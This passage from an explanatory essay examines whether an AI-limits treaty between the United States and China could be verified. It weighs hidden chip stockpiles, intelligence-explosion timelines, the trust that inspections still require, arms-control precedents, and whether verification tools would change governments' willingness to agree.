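The quoted range covers only a Chinese effort, but Beijing would also have reason to worry about an American one. The scenario assumes the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If American companies owned 140 million of them (an invented figure), hiding 1% would give the United States 1.4 million, almost as many as the median estimate for China.

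### Could a hidden project win?

The authors argue that the chips that inspectors failed to find would be too few to matter for a long time. According to Alexander, they calculate that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving their successors faster and faster) and gain a decisive advantage.

This depends on how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long on a tenth of the computing power (80% range: 3.5 to eight times). Suppose the explosion would take a leading project one year, and a hidden project has a hundredth of its computing power. If each tenfold reduction slows the explosion by the same factor, the hidden project would need 6 × 6 = 36 years, or 12 to 64 years across that range.

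The scenario gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. That conclusion depends on how much the government values winning. If failure means a loss of 1, in arbitrary units, a 10% chance is worth taking whenever victory is worth more than 9. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might value victory that highly.

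A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain even if its hidden project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the Americans down. That slowdown is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, because China would also get it by complying, and exposure of a hidden project could end the slowdown.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Under Plan A, AI companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so a hidden project could read it. The plan therefore calls for most progress to come from additional chips, which a hidden project can't copy, while regulators hold back improvements in algorithms. Another reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. Alexander accepts that if dangerous AI ever needs only as many computers as a university laboratory has, agreements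 of this kind will become impossible, because anyone could hide that many.

A hidden project could also steal the weights of a model trained elsewhere, and would then need far less computing power. In the scenario, the parties quickly become confident that they can prevent such theft. The AI Futures Project says the plan could still work if this took longer, but that it depends to some extent on the parties eventually agreeing whether such theft is possible. Its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and say they are still substantially uncertain. They hope lie detectors and AI auditors that protect privacy will eventually make hidden projects much easier to find, but neither is ready to support a treaty.

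### What must the parties still trust?

Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning that each side would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat as hard as it could. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to spy.

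Engineers can reduce some of this dependence. Random selection and matching results from both sides' computers reduce the need to trust the hardware, and teams of inspectors can watch one another. But no device can settle what counts as evidence. Suppose China declares the equivalent of two million H100s and American analysts had expected 2.6 million. The other 600,000 might be hidden, or they might never have existed, since Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million. Somebody has to decide how large a gap justifies an inspection, and whether China has to explain a gap that may come from an American mistake.

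A related criticism is that the scenario never says how the two governments would decide which kinds of training to forbid. One member of the team behind the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that even a loose arrangement with far more transparency would improve on the present. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo compared the cooperation he envisions to that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact without fully trusting each other, much as the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project while the two countries were allies.

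This is a fair answer to the claim that rivals can't work together without trusting each other. But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose defeat both could recognise, and their cooperation did not last long afterwards. Friedman notes that the agreement's proposers themselves see about a 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. "Trustless" therefore describes only the monitoring, which is meant to work without goodwill. The governments would still need some goodwill to keep accepting its results.

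### When openness is a danger

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that verification can itself prevent an agreement. A government can accept inspections only if they reveal enough to expose cheating but too little to help its rival attack it. For many weapons, no inspections meet both conditions, so both sides keep arming even though they would prefer a limit. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's fear of the UN inspectors had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security apparatus.

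A tap that sends out only fingerprints, or an evaluation computer that releases only a pass or fail, is meant to avoid this trade-off. Either can protect secrets in the data, such as a model's weights or a customer's question, but not secrets about the building. Inspectors who install a tap learn where the data centre is, how it gets its power and how well it is guarded, all of which would help someone planning an attack. This may not matter much for a large commercial site, which satellites can see anyway, but it could be reason enough to refuse inspectors at a military one.

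Searching for undeclared chips is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Suppose American officials suspect that a Chinese tunnel contains AI servers, but it contains missiles. An instrument could in principle report only whether there are AI chips inside, but somebody would have to take it into the tunnel. Beijing would also learn from the request alone which tunnels American intelligence had noticed. China would face the same problem if it asked to see an American bunker.

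Cryptographic commitments could help a little. Each government could commit to a complete list of its sites on the first day and reveal the entries one at a time as confidence grew. Alexander Glaser, a physicist who worked on the zero-knowledge warhead measurement, proposed something similar for nuclear declarations with two colleagues in 2019. If anyone later found a site that was not on the list, its owner couldn't claim to have declared it, but the list wouldn't help anyone find the site.

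Plan A would instead make the parties more exposed. They would publish their research and build new data centres where the other side could destroy them if the agreement failed, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The aim is for a collapse to return both sides to roughly where they started, without years of extra chips to race with. Friedman objects that such data centres would be valuable hostages, and that a false alarm could tempt a government to seize or destroy them before its rival acted. Coe and Vaynman's argument supports him, since governments have refused arms control over much smaller risks. The AI Futures Project is itself interested in a version in which companies would share only part of their research, and asks whether it would be easier to agree on.

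### Would a ready tool change political will?

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes an interview in which US Vice-President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this the assurance dilemma and expect that it could become the main obstacle to slowing the race. Ammann also helped write the flexHEG studies, so she is not a neutral judge of whether such technology is needed.

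Friedman thinks the race has another cause. Governments may understand the dangers and still disagree about who should keep the technological lead. Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Monitoring can't make either government accept a division of the gains that it finds unacceptable.

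The two explanations predict different effects from the same tool. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, an open race at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 7, and holding back alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when

*p* > 4/7, or about 57%

A tool that raised the government's confidence from 50% to 90% would change its decision. But a government that expected to win an open race, and valued that race at 12, would turn down mutual restraint even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

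Vance's answer fits the first case better, because he gave China's behaviour as a reason for his doubt. But he called it only part of the reason, and he didn't say that the United States would pause if it could verify that China had paused. He might have given the same answer if he simply wanted to win.

The workshop on AI verification that Cankaya attended reached no clear consensus on how far a tested, ready system would change leaders' decisions. Participants pointed out that people who support the race despite considering it reckless usually justify it by saying that others won't stop, a fear that verification would directly address. But governments currently seem to think that the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and participants did not expect the possibility of verification alone to change that.

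Arms control shows that a good verification tool is not enough to bring a treaty into force, and not always necessary. Most of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works, yet the treaty has still not entered into force, while states agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification. The strongest evidence that tools help is the 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests, which entered into force only after the US and Soviet governments had tried out their instruments together and agreed on a protocol. But relations between the two countries had also improved greatly by then, and nobody can say how much each change contributed.

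### Build first or negotiate first?

A government that doesn't want limits on AI could use verification work as an excuse for delay, promising to accept limits once the tools are good enough and then raising the standard. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. That would mean Washington doesn't need finished verification tools before it acts, but if he is wrong, the United States would give up part of its lead without knowing what China was doing.

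Negotiators might also choose a weak rule because a tool can check it. For example, they could ban large training runs in declared data centres but leave reinforcement learning almost untouched. Years of "compliant" results would then reassure the public about a rule that prevented very little. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly asked people to stop writing as if limits on giant data centres were enough to prevent human extinction. A shortage of tools would make this danger worse, though, because negotiators would have fewer rules they could check.

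Despite his criticism, Friedman calls research on verification a sensible investment. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and treat Plan A as a possible but distant endpoint. Those first steps need much of the same equipment as Plan A. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

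Cankaya's main argument for starting early is that leaders may change their minds suddenly, with little time left to act. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and he expects an American president to face the decision on a deal with China in 2028 or 2029. If engineers started building the monitoring equipment only after that decision and needed one to two years, it would be ready between 2029 and 2031.
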